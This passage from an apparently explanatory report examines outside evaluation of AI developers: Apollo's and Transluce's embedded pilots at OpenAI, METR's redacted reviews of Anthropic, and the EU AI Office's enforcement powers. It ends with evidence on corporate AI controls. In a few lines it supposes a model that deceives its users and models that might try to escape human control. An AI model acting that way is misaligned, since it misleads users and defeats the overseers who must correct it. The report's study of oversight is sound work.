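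| Goodfire | Studying models' internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the pilot's limits publicly as essential to the agreement with OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

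Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. If its researchers find that a model available only inside OpenAI deceives its users, they can report this to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but they will not disclose it publicly.

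Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes the company's reply that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

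The restriction on conversations is serious because employees often know when nobody maintains a safeguard or everyone distrusts a test. An outsider reading documents may never think to ask about such problems, and employees who have to go through the company first will be less likely to mention them.

### How independent is the checking?

Gyges (2026) rejects even Anthropic's arrangement, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself has disclosed connections of a kind that might require an accountant to step aside from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works alongside some of those employees in a research centre.

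METR's published reviews of Anthropic partly answer this criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would probably not have published either finding. But Gyges is right that METR has no authority to make the company act on its findings.

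Redaction is a more immediate problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the October agreement allowed redactions only in narrow categories. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since speeding up other developers could also make AI development riskier, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgement on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

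Cotra (2026) thinks such trust is premature, as she explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An accountant can verify a company's books because accountants agree on how to keep them. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so auditors do not yet have a standard claim to verify. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can work out what the standards should be. The argument is weaker for the more ordinary measures, because an outsider could already check a filter's miss rate or compare a training-data summary with the data. Apollo will see some of OpenAI's training data, but none of the four assignments is to check the company's public training-data summary, its watermarks or its handling of conversations about suicide.

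### What the European Union can demand

A company can't revoke a regulator's access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request the source code or access to the model through a programming interface. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that breaks the rules or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

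The Commission had announced no such fine by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Until it completes an investigation, nobody can tell whether the AI Office has the staff and technical skill to use its access well.

### Companies that use AI

Most businesses buy a model from someone else and add their own controls, and will never host a METR team. There is much less evidence about these controls. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI. It is also unclear whether the developer or the buyer should be held responsible for harm.

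Information about what companies do comes mainly from surveys in which managers describe their own firms. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that staff checked everything it produced before use. In another, from November 2025, respondents said their organisations were trying to manage an average of four AI risks, up from two in 2022. A manager who reports "human review" may mean a careful check or a quick skim.

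No published study seems to show that companies with particular controls have fewer AI incidents than similar companies without them. IBM's 2025 report on data breaches comes close. Of the organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application, 97% said they lacked proper access controls for AI. This would be weak evidence for access controls, however, if 97% of the organisations without a breach lacked them too.

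Counting incidents can't fill the gap, because a company that looks for problems finds more of them. Suppose two insurers use the same chatbot. One reviews conversations every week and finds 9 of its 10 serious errors. The other reviews none and learns of 4 of its 20 serious errors from complaints. The first insurer reports more errors even though it made half as many.

Companies also differ in how much they use AI and for what. McKinsey found that the organisations that gained most from AI tried to manage more risks than others but were also more likely to report some kinds of harm, probably because they used AI for about twice as many purposes. Unknown levels of use also make public incident counts hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, but nobody knows how many times people used AI in either year or how many incidents went unreported.

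An insurer could get better evidence by switching on a control, such as checking answers against sources, for a random half of its branches. Reviewers who didn't know which branches had the control could then judge 1,000 answers from each half. This would show whether the control reduces common mistakes. But if a dangerous answer occurs once in 10,000, each sample would probably contain none, and the insurer would have to rely on staged attacks instead.
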